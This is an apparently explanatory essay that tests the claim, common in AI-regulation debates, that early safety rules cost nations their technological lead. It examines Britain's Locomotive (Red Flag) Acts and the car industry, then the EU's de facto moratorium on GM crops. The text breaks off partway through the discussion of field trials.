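# How strong is the historical evidence that early safety rules cost nations technological leadership?

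## What is the claim that safety rules cost nations their lead, and what would prove it?

A common objection to regulating artificial intelligence is that a nation which puts safety rules on a new technology before other nations do will lose the technology to them, as inventors, factories and profits move abroad and do not return. Those who make this argument usually have China in mind as the rival. For evidence they cite the history of older technologies, above all in Victorian Britain, where Parliament in 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every mechanically powered vehicle on the road.

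Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, made the comparison in the DC Journal soon after leading AI firms agreed voluntary standards with the US government in 2023. He asked whether policymakers were "red flagging" the next leap in innovation and "handing an advantage to our authoritarian adversaries". At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned, without mentioning the history, that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A columnist in The Times of London, defending driverless cars and AI against their critics on 17 September 2025, wrote that the 1865 Act "certainly stunted any early car industry". Human Progress republished the column as *Don't Slam the Brakes on Technological Progress*.

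Other writers use the same episode to make a milder point. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, a 2024 post for the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell argued that the man with the flag "delayed the gains from faster travel" and lulled the public into a false sense of security. Howell also believes that both Europe and the United States had such rules, in which case no country would have gained on another. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that opponents held up driverless cars in America, leaving an "invisible graveyard" of people whom the cars might have saved. A country could suffer either loss and still lead the world, so evidence for these claims does not show that a country lost its lead.

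The claim also has critics. *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation* (Hogg, 2025) reports that Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sponsored an AI bill in the British Parliament, dismissed that choice in May 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, identifies three assumptions behind the case for dropping safety rules: that a lead won by speed will last, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a nation safer. Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. But Abiri treats history as briefly as the other side does. The paper's claim that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD" needs the same kind of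 proof as claims about red flags.

Three cases carry most of the historical weight.

The Locomotive Acts were the British laws of 1861, 1865 and 1878 on mechanically powered road vehicles. The 1865 Act is popularly called the Red Flag Act because of its flag requirement. Critics blame the Acts for the motor industry growing up in Germany, France and the United States before it did in Britain.

GM crops are crops that breeders have altered by genetic engineering, often by adding DNA from another species. The European Union approved no new GM crops between the late 1990s and 2004. This pause is called the de facto moratorium because no law banned approvals. Critics say it drove plant biotechnology to America.

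Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, which is the basic technique of genetic engineering. From 1976, the US National Institutes of Health required the laboratories it funded to use containment, meaning laboratory barriers and deliberately weakened host organisms that keep engineered organisms from escaping. Some say this oversight slowed American science, while others say stricter rules caused Japan and parts of Europe to fall behind. The case fits neither argument neatly, because the United States both regulated early and came out ahead.

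### A footnote and its sources

The Red Flag story shows how the claim gets repeated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a student note published in the Washington University Law Review in July, discusses California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have set safety rules for the largest AI models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Lindsey wants AI rules that draw on more technical expertise, and he spends many pages on American steamboat and food laws that were too weak. He uses the Red Flag Acts as an example of laws that were too strict. He writes that "the damage had been done" by the time Parliament relented in 1896, and that commentators "then and since" have argued that Britain lost its early lead in the automobile because of three decades of delay, to the benefit of France, Germany and the United States.

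In footnote 137, attached to that sentence, Lindsey writes that proving the sentiment correct is "beyond the scope of this Note", and that his argument requires only that the sentiment existed before the Acts, during them and up to at least 2015. That is candid, but it is a much smaller claim than the one in the main text, where he later finds that the costs of the law "far outweighed" its benefits and draws a lesson for AI. A reader who skips the footnote will think someone has shown that the Acts lost Britain its lead.

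Lindsey supports the footnote with a parliamentary debate, a history and a newspaper column. The debate, held in the House of Commons on 26 April 1865, appears in full in Hansard, the record of Parliament. Members argued over whether the man should walk sixty yards ahead of the engine or a hundred (sixty won, by 73 votes to 35). They also argued about lamps, weak bridges, the narrow lanes of Devon and whether well-bred horses take fright less easily than others. Several treated the bill as a help to farmers, who needed to move steam engines between farms. A Mr Ayrton came nearest to the later complaint, because he suspected that engines doing ten miles an hour would obstruct London's traffic less than engines doing two. Nobody mentioned a foreign competitor or a British industry at risk. Karl Benz did not build his motor car until twenty years later, so nobody could have spoken of a lead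 in motor cars.

The history is T. R. Nicholson's three-volume *The Birth of the British Motor Car*, by far the most serious of the three sources. Lindsey cites no page in it for the lost lead. The pages he cites elsewhere concern complaints by members of Parliament in the 1870s, again before the petrol car existed. Nor does Nicholson describe simple suppression. Nicholson (1982) opens *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, a chapter on the period of the Acts, by observing that the first Act led to "a more rapid growth in the numbers of road steamers", because it gave the machines legal recognition and freed them from discriminatory tolls.

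In the remaining source, a short column for The Independent called *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, Marsden (2015) quotes an unnamed writer as saying that the Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain". He does not write that any other country took a lead as a result. If anything, he ends by suggesting the opposite, that British motorists may have "had it lucky", since an 1896 bill in Pennsylvania would have made drivers who met livestock take their cars apart and hide the pieces in the bushes.

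A mistake about dates shows how these accounts repeat one another. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, though it still required somebody to walk in front, as Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) explains. Marsden wrote that the Act of 1896 "scrapped the flag". Lindsey, who cites Marsden for other details, also has the flag surviving until 1896. So does Kyprianou, a law student at the Open University, whose blog post on driverless cars copies Marsden's sentence about the repeal almost word for word and cites Marsden's column for the statement that the Act dealt the early car industry "a crushing blow". The references go back no further than Marsden's unnamed writer.

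The claim could still be true, since a poor citation is no evidence about what happened in the 1890s, and people close to the events did complain. In *Reminiscences*, a chapter he wrote for a motoring handbook in 1902, the Scottish judge Sir John Macdonald thought that progress had been delayed by "more than half a century". He was complaining about delay, though, not about foreigners getting ahead. More than half a century also reaches back well before 1865, so he cannot have had only the flag rule in mind.

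### Three kinds of leadership

The claim is hard to test partly because technological leadership can mean being ahead of other nations in inventing a technology, producing it or using it, and a country may lead in one of these without leading in the others. Germany led in inventing the petrol car. Benz had one running in 1885, and Gottlieb Daimler, working independently, had another in 1886. But a few years later the Parisian firm Panhard et Levassor acquired the French rights to Daimler's patents and reorganised its factory to build cars, and by 1900 French firms were making more cars than German firms.

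How widely a country uses a technology is also a separate question from whether it invented it. According to Autocar, Britain in 1895 had no car maker of its own and perhaps six cars, a decade behind France and Germany. The number of cars measures adoption and does not by itself explain why British engineers had not invented the car ten years earlier.

The distinction matters because a safety rule usually affects one kind of leadership directly and the others indirectly, if at all. A speed limit on public roads makes a vehicle less useful to its owner, so it affects adoption first. It affects invention only if the prospect of finding no buyers discourages engineers. Laboratory rules affect research first, and production may suffer later or not at all, since a firm can license an invention from abroad, as Panhard did. The evidence differs too: patents and first working machines bear on invention,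 output and exports on production, and the number of cars on the road or hectares under a crop on adoption. Writers who confuse these kinds of leadership can make a modest loss look like a total one.

A defender of the claim can reply that the three are links in a chain. Suppose a rule shrinks the home market for a few years. Investors then back firms abroad, and those firms learn by making the product, so their costs fall. Suppliers set up nearby, and workers carry skills between firms. When the first country repeals its rule, its firms face rivals with lower costs, better products and the best engineers. On this account, even a short-lived rule can do lasting harm if it comes while an industry is settling in one place or another. The idea is plausible, and economists have long studied this kind of self-reinforcing advantage, but we still need to check whether it happened in the cases people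 cite.

### Four questions to put to each case

To establish that a safety rule cost a nation its lead, one would need to answer yes to four questions:

1. Was the country ahead, or on course to be?
2. Did the rule bind the relevant activity at the relevant time?
3. Did the activity fall behind that of comparable countries for reasons that other causes cannot explain?
4. Did the loss last?

The test includes the words "or on course to be" because a rule might stop a lead before anyone could see it, and counting only visible leads would miss the worst damage. Anyone defending the claim still has to show some sign of the coming lead, such as working prototypes, patents, or firms raising money. General industrial strength is not enough, because a country can be excellent at steam engines and have nobody working on petrol ones.

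A binding rule changes what people do. A rule that people ignore, or that forbids something nobody was about to do, is not binding. A speed limit of four miles an hour does not bind a machine that can only go three, but it may begin to bind decades later, when somebody builds a faster one. A law can therefore start to matter years after Parliament passed it.

The question about other causes is the hardest to answer because it requires a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. If a town bans fireworks and has no fires that summer, the counterfactual is the number of fires it would have had without the ban, which might also have been zero. Historians cannot rerun the summer, but they can look at a similar town that had no ban, which is why the question refers to comparable countries. The best comparisons come from natural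 experiments, where similar groups happen to fall under different rules, as when a new border puts half of a fishing village under one country's net regulations and half under another's.

Comparisons between whole nations are seldom that clean. The usual problem is a confounder, another cause that was present at the same time as the rule and could explain the same outcome. For example, if a country starts to license its glassmakers in the year its coal runs out, and the glassworks close, the coal shortage could explain the closures. Britain, France, Germany and the United States differed in many ways besides their traffic laws, and any of those differences could be a confounder.

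Causation may also run in reverse, with a weak industry leading to strict rules. Legislators find it easiest to restrict a product that few of their own voters make. For example, a country with two failing shipyards might pass a severe ship safety law because no shipbuilder is powerful enough to stop it. A century later, somebody might notice the law and the missing shipyards and wrongly conclude that the law caused the industry's decline.

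The usual list of regulatory failures suffers from selection on the outcome, which means the cases were chosen because they ended in decline. This makes the suspected cause look stronger than it is. Someone who studied only bankrupt bakeries might find that nearly all had undergone hygiene inspections, without learning that the surviving bakeries had too. Similarly, cautionary tales about regulation leave out industries that faced early safety rules and went on to lead the world. Even solid evidence that the Locomotive Acts ruined British motoring would show only that early rules can make a nation lose its lead, not how often they do.

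The last of the four questions distinguishes a setback from a lost lead. If a country's researchers lose two years to a rule and then catch up, the rule has set them back, perhaps badly, but other nations have not taken the lead. How long a loss must last to count as a lost lead is a matter of judgment, and a short gap could matter more for a fast-moving technology than it did for cars.

Records of nineteenth-century events may be too thin to meet these demanding standards. If the answer to any of the four questions is clearly no, the claim that the rule caused the nation to lose its lead fails. If an answer can't be determined, the claim may still be true, but it isn't certain.

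A safety rule can be bad even if it didn't lose a nation its lead. It may waste people's time, protect nobody, or keep a useful machine from the public for years in a country that was never going to lead in that technology. A rule that loses a country an industry might also save enough lives to be worth it. Motor Sport describes how William Arnold drove through the Kent village of Paddock Wood in January 1896 at about eight miles an hour with nobody walking in front. A constable gave chase and caught up with him half an hour later. The fines and costs came to more than four pounds, a considerable sum at the time, for an offence that Parliament largely abolished later that year. It is hard to see what good this did anyone. But the car was a Benz that Arnold had imported from Germany, so another country was already making cars before he was fined.

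## Did the Locomotive Acts cost Britain the early motor industry?

The law that Walter Arnold broke was thirty years old. Parliament had written it for traction engines, the heavy steam machines that hauled wagons and threshing gear between farms, and had never adapted it to cars. Whether the law caused Britain to lose the early motor industry depends on what it required at each date and which machines it kept off the road.

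### The law from 1861 to 1896

| Act | Speed limit in country and town | Minimum crew | Person walking ahead | Red flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 and 5 mph | Two | No | No |
| 1865 | 4 and 2 mph | Three | At least 60 yards ahead | Yes |
| 1878 | 4 and 2 mph | Three | At least 20 yards ahead | Not under national law |
| 1896, for vehicles under three tons | 14 mph, cut to 12 by regulation | None | No | No |

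Parliament passed the *Locomotive Act 1861* partly to help road locomotives. In the preamble, it predicted that they would become common and admitted that the tolls on some roads might be "prohibitory". The Act capped those tolls, but it also let the Home Secretary restrict engines wherever local authorities complained of danger. By 1865 many owners objected to his orders. The Earl of Hardwicke, who moved the second Act in the House of Lords, complained that the orders had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable form of traction, as Hansard records. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, had already told the Commons that he had never banned an engine, according to Hansard. He had, however, confined engines in several districts to the night, generally from ten or eleven until six or seven in the morning. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, said he would have to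 give the engines up if such restrictions continued.

The 1865 Act was therefore a bargain in which its sponsors offered lower speeds and a third crew member, who would walk in front, in return for an end to the Home Secretary's orders. The famous clause about this man reached its final form late. The Commons had voted by 90 to 32 that he should walk at most sixty yards ahead, and Lord Carnarvon told the Lords that he would signal with his hand. The finished Act, as quoted in Mental Floss's *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, required him to walk at least sixty yards ahead and carry "a Red Flag constantly displayed".

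In 1878 Parliament cut the distance the walker had to keep ahead of the vehicle to twenty yards in England, dropped the flag requirement and told the walker to help with horses where necessary. According to *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (Worcester People and Places, 2023), local authorities could still insist on a flag, but the Act did not specify its size. Henry Hewetson, who sold Benz engines in England, took advantage of this by having his young son carry a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it, which infuriated the police.

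The mistaken belief that national law required the red flag until 1896 is as old as the repeal. Hansard records three conflicting accounts from ministers. Henry Chaplin, who introduced the repealing bill in the Commons on 30 June 1896, told members that somebody still had to walk twenty yards ahead waving a red flag. Lord Harris, who took the bill through the Lords, also mentioned a flag but put the man forty yards ahead. George Shaw Lefevre, who had introduced an earlier bill in June 1895, left out the flag but thought that another man had to walk behind. This confusion helps explain why later writers got the law wrong.

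The 1896 Act came into force on 14 November. According to vLex's text of the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, it exempted vehicles from the earlier Acts if they weighed under three tons unladen, towed no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible smoke. Heavier engines stayed under the old rules.

### Steam on the road

Britain had steam passenger vehicles thirty years before the Red Flag Act. Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* mentions a steam omnibus, built by an engineer named Hancock, that carried passengers between the City of London and Paddington for a few months in 1833. Such machines were heavy and hard to manoeuvre, and they met opposition. According to Hansard, one member of Parliament recalled in 1877 that the trustees of a road near Glasgow had tried to get rid of a steam coach in the 1830s by raising the tolls. When that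 failed, he said, they covered the road with broken stone, which shattered the wheels daily, and the strain eventually burst the boiler and killed the passengers. Railways were also taking the long-distance traffic. The steam coach had failed well before the first Locomotive Act was passed in 1861, so the Acts cannot be why.

The first of the Acts helped steam road transport, since Nicholson found that road steamers multiplied after it. Its main promoters gained the least from it, though they had high hopes at the time. One firm, the Endless Railway Traction Engine Company, tried to raise £30,000 in August 1861 and stressed to investors that road steamers now paid the same tolls as horse-drawn vehicles.

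Heavy steam traction kept growing under the stricter Act of 1865. In 1877 the member introducing a new locomotives bill told the Commons that all the manufacturers reported faster growth in the past five years than in any earlier period. Manufacturers had reasons to say so, and another member pointed out that twelve of the fifteen witnesses before a select committee in 1873 had an interest in promoting the engines. But opponents also feared that engines would soon cover the whole country. Foreman-Peck cites an estimate of perhaps 8,000 traction-engine threshers on British roads in the 1890s. Travelling at walking pace was little disadvantage to a farmer who needed to move a ten-ton engine to the next farm.

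The speed limit of four miles an hour made light passenger carriages impractical. The Earl of Caithness told the Lords in 1865 that he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse, though he had "no doubt frightened many people". At four miles an hour that journey would have taken forty hours. In 1877 a member of Parliament was still hoping to see light passenger engines on the roads at nine or ten miles an hour. The limit constrained anyone who wanted to build one, and it may well have stopped British engineers from trying.

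It is less clear how much Britain lost by this. Foreman-Peck argues that steam became practical for personal transport only when builders replaced coal with petrol or paraffin, which made light designs possible. American firms then sold many steam cars, and in 1900 they made more steam cars than petrol cars. But by 1904 all but 300 of the 21,692 cars made in the United States had internal combustion engines. In France, which had no red flag rule, only nine of the 322 firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904 chose steam. A British steam carriage industry in the 1870s would have had a head start in a technology that car makers everywhere later abandoned.

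Building steam vehicles might still have taught British engineers about steering, springs and light frames, and some of that knowledge would have carried over to petrol cars. The French firm De Dion-Bouton, for example, built the steamer that finished fastest in a French race of July 1897, and in 1902 its small petrol car took the second-highest marks among the cheaper cars in a 650-mile British trial. No British firm could have developed its cars this way on public roads while the limit was four miles an hour.

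Fear of accidents was only part of the reason for these limits. Hansard records that in May 1865 a Mr Greenwood tried to have the bill rejected because engines would wear out the roads, and that members were still arguing in 1878 about how deeply the cross-bars on engine wheels cut into the surface. Ratepayers paid for the repairs. Even if Parliament had not worried about nervous horses, it would probably have restricted heavy engines, though it would have had less reason to restrict light ones.

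### Petrol cars and the police

The Acts and the petrol car overlapped for eleven years, from Benz's first car in 1885 to November 1896. For much of that time the industry was tiny everywhere, so the law had little to hold back. Only nine vehicles finished the race from Paris to Bordeaux and back in June 1895. *The growth of motor traffic* (1963), part of the Buchanan Report on traffic for the British government, dates the first car on British roads to 1888 and concludes that the Acts prevented the invention from taking root "for a few years".

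The law did restrict motorists in those years. The finishers in the 1895 race averaged nearly twelve miles an hour, three times the British limit on country roads. Motorists could not escape the Acts by arguing that a car was not a locomotive. Lord Harris told the Lords that the courts had applied the Acts even to a mechanically driven tricycle, which legally needed three attendants. George Johnston tried the argument in Glasgow after police caught him driving through the city centre on 4 January 1896, during hours when locomotives were banned there. Arnold tried it in Kent a few weeks later. Both lost, as Snopes recounts in *Walter Arnold, January 1896*. Arnold faced four summonses: having too small a crew with nobody in front, not displaying his name and address, exceeding two miles an hour, and having no licence.

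The penalties were light. Johnston could have paid £5 or gone to prison for a month, but the judge fined him two shillings and sixpence. Rich enthusiasts could afford such fines, and some took the risk. Evelyn Ellis drove his French Panhard 56 miles on 5 July 1895 and campaigned for a change in the law, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Motor car*. But a manufacturer needs customers who want to obey the law, and a car that may legally go no faster than a pedestrian has little to offer them. The licence made a car even less attractive. Shaw Lefevre said that it cost £10 for every county in which the owner used the vehicle.

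Ministers of both parties said the law was keeping cars out. Shaw Lefevre, a Liberal, called their use "practically prohibited" in Britain, though there were plenty of them in Paris. In March 1896 Lord Harris, speaking for the Conservative government that followed, said the existing rules "prevented the use, and consequently the manufacture" of light locomotives (Hansard). Chaplin added that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that, as he understood it, foreigners held all the chief patents.

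The bill's opponents did not dispute the point, although its promoters had a motive to exaggerate the harm done by the law they wanted to replace. Dr Tanner, an Irish member who mocked the bill at length, complained that a car cost £250, was bound to break down within a fortnight and had become a nuisance in Paris, but he never suggested that Britons were already free to drive one. A. J. Mundella's remark in the same debate that "we had handicapped ourselves by legislation too much already" is not clearly about the Red Flag Act, because he went on to say that this was why Britain was behind in electricity and the telephone.

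The British inventor Edward Butler showed drawings of a petrol tricycle in London in 1884, before Benz had a car running, and a Greenwich firm built the machine for him a few years later. By 1890 he had abandoned it, saying that the authorities would not allow it on the roads. One abandoned tricycle does not establish a national lead, and nobody knows whether Butler could have made it into a product. Defenders of the claim rarely mention him, though his case is the kind of evidence they need.

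### How far behind was Britain, and for how long?

The table's figures up to 1904 come from Foreman-Peck, who gives no output for Britain or Germany in 1900 or 1904. The 1913 figures come from *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures* in Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history.

| Country | Firms that began making cars, 1895–1904 | Cars made in 1900 | Cars made in 1904 | Motor vehicles made in 1913 |
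|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 334 | No figure | No figure | 34,000 |
| France | 322 | About 5,800 | About 16,900 | 45,000 |
| Germany | 94 | No figure | No figure | 23,000 |
| United States | 630 | 4,192 | 21,692 | About 400,000 |

By 1913, Britain was making about 50% more vehicles than Germany, the country that had invented the petrol car. This counts against the view that the Acts handed the industry to the Germans. The British figure needs some caution because it includes commercial vehicles, as well as 6,139 Fords that the company's British factory built from kits shipped from America. Without the Fords, Britain still made nearly 28,000 vehicles. A stricter method is to add up the output of individual British firms, which Grace's Guide lists, drawing partly on the economic historian S. B. Saul. The firms on that list made 29,066 vehicles, or about 22,900 without Ford. Even this count,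 the least favourable to Britain, puts it roughly level with Germany within seventeen years of repeal, and it probably understates the British total because the list leaves out at least one manufacturer.

The number of firms is a weaker measure, because many of them made very few cars. Butt (2018), in *Aspects of the automobile's diffusion in the North-West of England 1896-1939*, identified 138 manufacturers in and around Lancashire alone, many of them small and short-lived. The count does measure how many people thought they could make money from cars, and after 1896 that belief was no rarer in Britain than in France. In all three European countries, the number of new firms making petrol cars peaked in 1901.

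Car use grew quickly too. Britain had perhaps six cars in 1895. By early 1914, Grace's Guide puts the number in use at about 228,000 across Britain and Ireland, 40,000 more than a year before. But in the year to March 1914, Britain imported motor goods worth £7.3 million and exported only £3.8 million, so foreign makers still sold heavily in Britain.

France stayed ahead of Britain in output until the First World War, but Britain overtook it between the wars. Church (1994), in *The rise and decline of the British motor industry*, titles his account of the years before 1914 "The origins of British pre-eminence in Europe". Historians have long disagreed about how backward the British industry was then. Ville (1990), in *The Motor Vehicle Industry*, thinks the steady progress of British motor engineering casts doubt on the country's supposed technological backwardness.

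The United States was the only country to take a lasting lead. In 1913 it made about twelve times as many vehicles as Britain, but also nine times as many as France and seventeen times as many as Germany, neither of which had required a man to walk in front of vehicles. American output was lower than French output in 1900, and the gap opened later, as American firms turned to mass production. Wayne Lewchuk, an economist who studied how Ford's methods spread to Britain, associates those methods with unskilled labour, the moving assembly line and tighter control by managers over how hard people worked. A traffic law that Parliament repealed twelve years before Ford launched the Model T in 1908 explains very little of the American lead.

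### Other reasons for a slow start

Historians have proposed several other explanations, and in some of them the Red Flag Act plays no part. One is that Britain had plenty of coal and was very good at steam, so its engineers had less reason to develop engines that ran on gas or oil. This could explain why the petrol car was not a British invention, but Germany, where Benz and Daimler both worked, was also rich in coal.

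Others point to the size of the home market. The United States had more buyers, which helps to explain why mass production began there, but market size does not explain why French firms led the world around 1900. Foreman-Peck attributes French demand to good roads as well as to the absence of prohibitive laws, and comparing French and British sales cannot separate the effects of the two.

Other explanations concern the engineers and the firms. British car makers cared more about individual design and technical quality than about cheap production or what customers wanted, and most large engineering companies stayed out of the business in its early years. These habits could account for the industry's slow growth after 1896, but they explain less well why Britain had no car maker at all in 1895, since craftsmanship did not prevent French firms from starting.

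The bicycle boom could have either helped or delayed the early motor industry. Thoms and Donnelly's *The Coventry Motor-Car Industry* describes how the city's cycle trade supplied the early car firms with capital, labour and technical knowledge. The boom peaked in 1896, the year of repeal, when so many workers moved to Coventry that builders could not house them. A mechanic or investor in Coventry that year already had a profitable product and might reasonably have put off trying a risky one. In the longer run the cycle trade was an advantage, and several of the city's cycle makers, including Singer, went on to make cars.

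The company promoter Harry Lawson registered the British Motor Syndicate in November 1895 and set up the Daimler Motor Company about two months later, both before Parliament had changed the law. He planned to buy up the important patents and make everyone else pay to use them. According to the Veteran Car Run website, John Scott Montagu, a member of Parliament and a keen motorist, told the Automobile Club in February 1900 that the industry's troubles since repeal were due to unsound finance, company boards without practical motorists, and Lawson, whose patents he described as "of little or no value". Montagu disliked traffic restrictions, which makes it significant that he blamed the way the industry was run.

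Lawson's timing supports both sides. Investors put money into British cars as soon as repeal looked likely, which suggests that the law had been deterring them, but also that the deterrent was easy to remove. Investors would not have rushed in if British engineers had been unable to make cars or British buyers had been uninterested in them.

### What a lost decade might have cost

Foreman-Peck makes the best case for the other side. He believes that the Acts "so restricted" motor vehicles that the incentive to invent in Britain was much weaker until 1896. He argues that businesses will not prepare to supply a market that the law has almost closed until they can clearly see that it exists, and by then firms abroad have the lead. On this view, it does not matter that Parliament acted quickly once people complained, because the damage was done earlier, when nobody had yet imagined the product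 they were losing.

There is good evidence for parts of this argument. French makers learned from racing, which tested their cars publicly over long distances. The average speed of finishers in the main French races rose from about 12 miles an hour in June 1895 to 31 in March 1900. British firms could not legally test at such speeds on the road even after repeal, because the new limit was 14 miles an hour and the government soon lowered it to 12. French and German car makers also had suppliers who had learned to make special steels for them, while comparable steel in Britain was very expensive. The German firm Krupp often undercut Sheffield's prices in its London catalogue. Lord Harris admitted that the officials who drafted the 1896 Act had worked "in the dark" because Britain had no light vehicles to learn from.

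The argument is weakest in moving from a late start to a lasting loss. Foreman-Peck asserts that foreign firms gained a lead but does not measure how long it lasted, since his paper is about why petrol beat steam and electricity. His main finding makes a permanent loss less likely. American firms began with steam, lost time on it and then copied European petrol designs within a few years. As late as 1905, Henry Ford was studying a light, strong part from a crashed French car. He learned that it was vanadium steel and brought over an Englishman who knew how to make it commercially. Three years later he launched the Model T. If a latecomer could learn the technology this way, a head start of a few years mattered less than the argument requires.

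British firms were copying too. A small car from MMC, a Coventry company that had grown out of Lawson's businesses, got the highest marks among the cheaper cars in the 1902 trial. A single trial is weak evidence about a whole industry, but this result would be surprising if the Acts had left British makers hopelessly behind.

### Putting the four questions

Britain was not ahead in petrol cars, and it was probably not on course to be. The case that it was on course rests on Butler's tricycle and on general strengths such as the cycle trade. Those strengths make a British lead conceivable, but Britain had no group of working prototypes or firms raising money before 1895. It did have a large heavy steam engine industry, which kept growing under the Acts.

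The rule's practical effect is much easier to establish. It hardly affected heavy steam vehicles, but it ruled out fast steam carriages from 1865 and petrol cars once there were any worth buying, mainly in the first half of the 1890s.

The remaining questions are whether other causes can explain why Britain fell behind, and whether it stayed behind. Britain had at least drawn level with Germany by 1913, so that loss did not last. The American lead did last, but France and Germany also fell behind the United States, and mass production explains that better than a British traffic law does. The popular claim that the Red Flag Act lost Britain the motor industry to all three countries is therefore wrong.

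The claim is stronger when Britain is compared with France. France had cars on its roads, races, customers and a growing group of manufacturers while British police were stopping the country's few motorists. The Acts very probably delayed motoring in Britain by several years and car production by some years. Even if they caused all of France's lead in 1913, that lead was 11,000 vehicles a year, and it later disappeared. A defender of the claim could answer that Britain was richer and should have been well ahead of France by then. Nobody can rule that out, because there was no country with the same roads, incomes and engineers but without the Acts to compare with Britain.

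## What did Europe's rules on genetically modified crops stop, and when?

In 2003 farmers grew GM crops on 67.7 million hectares worldwide, almost 43 million of them in the United States. The European Union had about 32,000 hectares, all of it maize in Spain, according to *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad, 2004). The de facto moratorium, which critics of regulation usually blame for this gap, only held up new approvals. Farmers in most other EU countries could legally have planted the same maize as Spanish growers but did not.

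### From laboratory to market

A GM crop takes eight to twelve years to develop. Scientists first find a useful gene, insert it into a plant and test the plant indoors. They then grow it in small outdoor trials to see whether the gene is stable and whether the crop harms anything around it. Regulators need the results of these trials before they can approve the crop for sale.

The European Union's *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) set separate rules for trials and for sales. To run a trial, a company or university had to notify the authority of the country where the field was, and that country decided whether to allow it. To sell a crop, a company applied to one country's authority, which had 90 days to reject the application or send it to the European Commission with a favourable opinion. Every other member state could then object, and if any did, the governments voted. Menrad notes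 that every GM crop that came up for approval in the 1990s drew an objection from at least one government.

Each approval specified how the crop could be used. Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean, approved in April 1996, could be imported and processed but not grown. Monsanto's MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, was approved in April 1998 for growing as well. A government that saw a risk to health or the environment could still provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory. Austria banned an insect-resistant maize in February 1997, 22 days after the EU approved it.

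| Step | Who decided | What happened during the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | National authorities | Remained legal |
| Field trial | The country where the trial took place | Remained legal, but numbers collapsed |
| Growing for sale | Member states and the Commission | No new approvals; old ones stayed valid |
| Import and processing | Member states and the Commission | No new approvals; old ones stayed valid |
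| Sale as food | Member states and the Commission, with a short cut for foods equivalent to existing ones | Only the short cut still worked |
| National ban | Any single government | Several countries kept or added bans |

Under a 1997 regulation, a company could put a food on the market by notifying the European Commission that it was "substantially equivalent" to an ordinary one. The Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) lists five products that took this short cut during the moratorium, all made from GM oilseed rape or cotton. The plants themselves were still waiting for approval in January 2004, so European farmers could not grow them for sale even though shops could sell their oil.

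### A pause that no law ordered

On 22 April 1998, Europe approved the last genetically modified food and feed crops before the moratorium. It approved two modified carnations on 20 October. Approvals then stopped, eight months before any government announced a halt.

At a meeting of environment ministers in Luxembourg in June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would work to halt all new approvals, for growing or for sale, until the EU had adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Seven other governments promised not to authorise any product until it had been shown to do no harm. Both texts are in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999).

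These were political declarations, and the ministers knew they had no power to suspend the directive. Michael Meacher, the British environment minister, told Parliament a week later that the Council's lawyers had confirmed this, according to Hansard. Britain joined neither group. The German minister, Jürgen Trittin, described the result as "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

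The five governments could block a decision in the Council of Ministers because they had 30 of its 87 votes and needed only 26. If ministers failed to decide within three months, the Commission could still approve a product by itself, but it did not use this power again until May 2004, when it approved an insect-resistant sweet maize for sale as food.

Meanwhile, applications went undecided for years. One for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape reached the Commission in January 1997, before the moratorium. The Commission's scientific committee gave a favourable opinion in May 1998, but the application was still pending in January 2004. An application for a Swedish potato with altered starch, which was never meant for people to eat, had reached the Commission in May 1998 and was also still pending.

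The five governments got the laws they wanted. A new directive replaced the old one in October 2002. It limited each approval to ten years, after which the company had to apply for renewal. It also required companies to keep monitoring a crop after it went on sale. In 2003 the EU gave the job of assessing GM food and feed to the new European Food Safety Authority, and extended labelling to products such as refined oil, in which no test can find the altered DNA. The moratorium ended in 2004.

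The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization, where the EU denied that a moratorium existed. The WTO (2006) panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up. It ruled that the EU had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute and that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. But it rejected the other complaints about the moratorium, so the EU did not have to loosen its approval laws.

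### The collapse in field trials

Field trials fell sharply even though the moratorium did not apply to them. The usual source for this is *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe*, published in March 2003. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre carried out the study with Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and Hohenheim University.

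*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) describes how the two researchers and their colleagues counted field trials. National authorities send the European Commission a summary of every trial notified to them. The team went through these summaries one by one, using the database as it stood in February 2002. They left out trials of organisms other than plants and assumed that every notified trial went ahead. They counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001. The annual number fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, when there were 61.

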